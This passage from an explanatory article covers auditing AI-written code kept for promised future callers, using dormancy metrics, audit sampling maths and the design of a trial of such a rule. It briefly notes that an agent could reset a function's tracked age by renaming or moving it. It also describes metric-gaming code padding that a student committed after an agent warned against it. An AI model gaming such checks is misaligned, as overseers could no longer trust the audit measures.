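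A high share of wrong deletions suggests that the detector misses callers. A very low share is reassuring only if the tool is deleting a reasonable number of functions and people report what breaks. Developers may rewrite a deleted function without telling anyone, so an auditor should look for new functions that resemble deleted ones. The share may also rise months after the deletions, because a yearly job may not fail until its next run.

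A long median time dormant suggests that teams request approval too early or that expired code stays in place. In the example, however, the median is 60 days because most helpers wait until the 60-day limit. The median would be the same if twice as many helpers gained a caller in the first month, so the team should also report how long the fulfilled helpers waited. As with feature flags, the median should come from a survival analysis, which also counts helpers that are still waiting.

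The median also depends on how the team tracks a function. If a renamed or moved function counts as new, an agent can reset its age by renaming or moving it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines that merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. Their estimate for code from the agent Devin changed from "modified later than human code" to "modified sooner" depending on how they tracked lines and which unit they counted, although few of these differences were statistically significant. A team should write down its method before it sees the results, and not change it afterwards.

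People sometimes produce unused code to meet a numerical target. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects with a target of 100,000 lines and found three with generated code that the application never used. In one, a student had told the agent "I need 100k lines of code." In another, the agent warned that creating files just to reach the target would be artificial inflation, and a day later the student committed about 104,000 lines of generated content. A team that rewards a high share of fulfilled approvals should likewise expect some callers written only to raise that share.

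### Auditing a sample of past claims

These measures depend on approval records, and those can be incomplete. An audit starts from the patches instead. Every six months, someone who didn't approve any of them lists the future-use claims in patches old enough for the promised date to have passed. The auditor then picks a sample at random and records what happened to each claim:

- the named caller arrived and ran in production
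- something else called the function
- the team had a real plan but dropped it
- no record of a plan exists from before the patch
- the auditor can't tell

A second person should classify some of the claims without seeing the first person's answers. The auditor should also look at the code, not just a tool's output. In *Is This Code Mine?*, an automatic audit flagged code files in 17 other projects as unreachable, but manual inspection found that none of the flagged code was unused. Some of the files were entry points that a framework calls.

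The auditor needs a separate count of claims for functions that the reviewer refused, because those functions couldn't gain callers. The auditor can instead check whether somebody later had to write something similar. If that happens often, the team is refusing too many functions.

The sample has to be large enough to separate a good result from a bad one. Suppose the team would be satisfied if 50 percent of claims came true and wants to notice if the real rate is only 30 percent. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula that can be written like this:

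$$N \ge \frac{(a\,s_0 + b\,s_1)^2}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

$p_0$ is the rate to test against (0.5), and $p_1$ is the rate the team wants to detect (0.3). $s_0$ and $s_1$ measure how much single claims vary at those rates, and are 0.5 and about 0.46. $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The team accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so $a$ is 1.96, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the lower rate, so $b$ is 0.84. The result is 47 claims, or 52 with the correction that NIST describes for counting whole items. At 40 helpers a week, that is about a tenth of one quarter's claims.

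If 16 of the 52 claims came true, the rate would be 31 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 to 44 percent. The interval excludes 50 percent, but it is wide. If the auditor couldn't classify five of the other claims, the team should also calculate the rate as if all five had come true, which gives 40 percent and makes the conclusion much less certain. The team would need about 204 claims to distinguish a rate of 40 percent from 50 percent. Comparing two agents with real rates of 30 and 50 percent requires a different formula, which gives about 93 claims from each agent.

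All these numbers assume that the claims are independent. If 20 of the 52 belong to one backup project and the company cancels it, all 20 fail together. Ignoring such links can produce misleading results. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line of code as independent, Devin's code appeared to be modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. That number fell to 3 when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. An auditor can reduce the problem by first drawing a sample of plans and then taking one claim from each.

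The team can also replace the invented figures in the earlier calculations with the audit's results when judging the agent's next claim and setting expiry dates.

### Trials on AI-written code

There seems to be no published trial of a sunset rule or a first-use review on AI-written code. Searches of research preprints found none, though a company may have run one without publishing it or described it elsewhere. The nearest research covers other parts of the problem. Watanabe and colleagues predicted which of an agent's methods developers would delete before merging, so their work doesn't cover what happens to code after it is approved. Rahman and colleagues followed code after merging, but they measured when somebody modified it, not whether anything called it.

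*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a partly similar system, which lists experiment flags whose values haven't changed for a long time. An AI model then finds and deletes references to those flags, simplifies the conditions and removes the dead code left behind. But the flags have no approval tied to a later use, and the model is used to remove code, not to propose keeping it.

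A company with many repositories could test the rule by applying it to a randomly chosen half of them. It should assign whole repositories rather than individual functions, because reviewers who learn to question future-use claims will probably do so for every function they see. After a year, it could compare the two groups by their unused functions, the hours spent on reviews and restorations, and the incidents in which old code ran unexpectedly. Those incidents are probably too rare for one company to measure a difference, so the trial would mostly show whether the rule saves more work than it creates.
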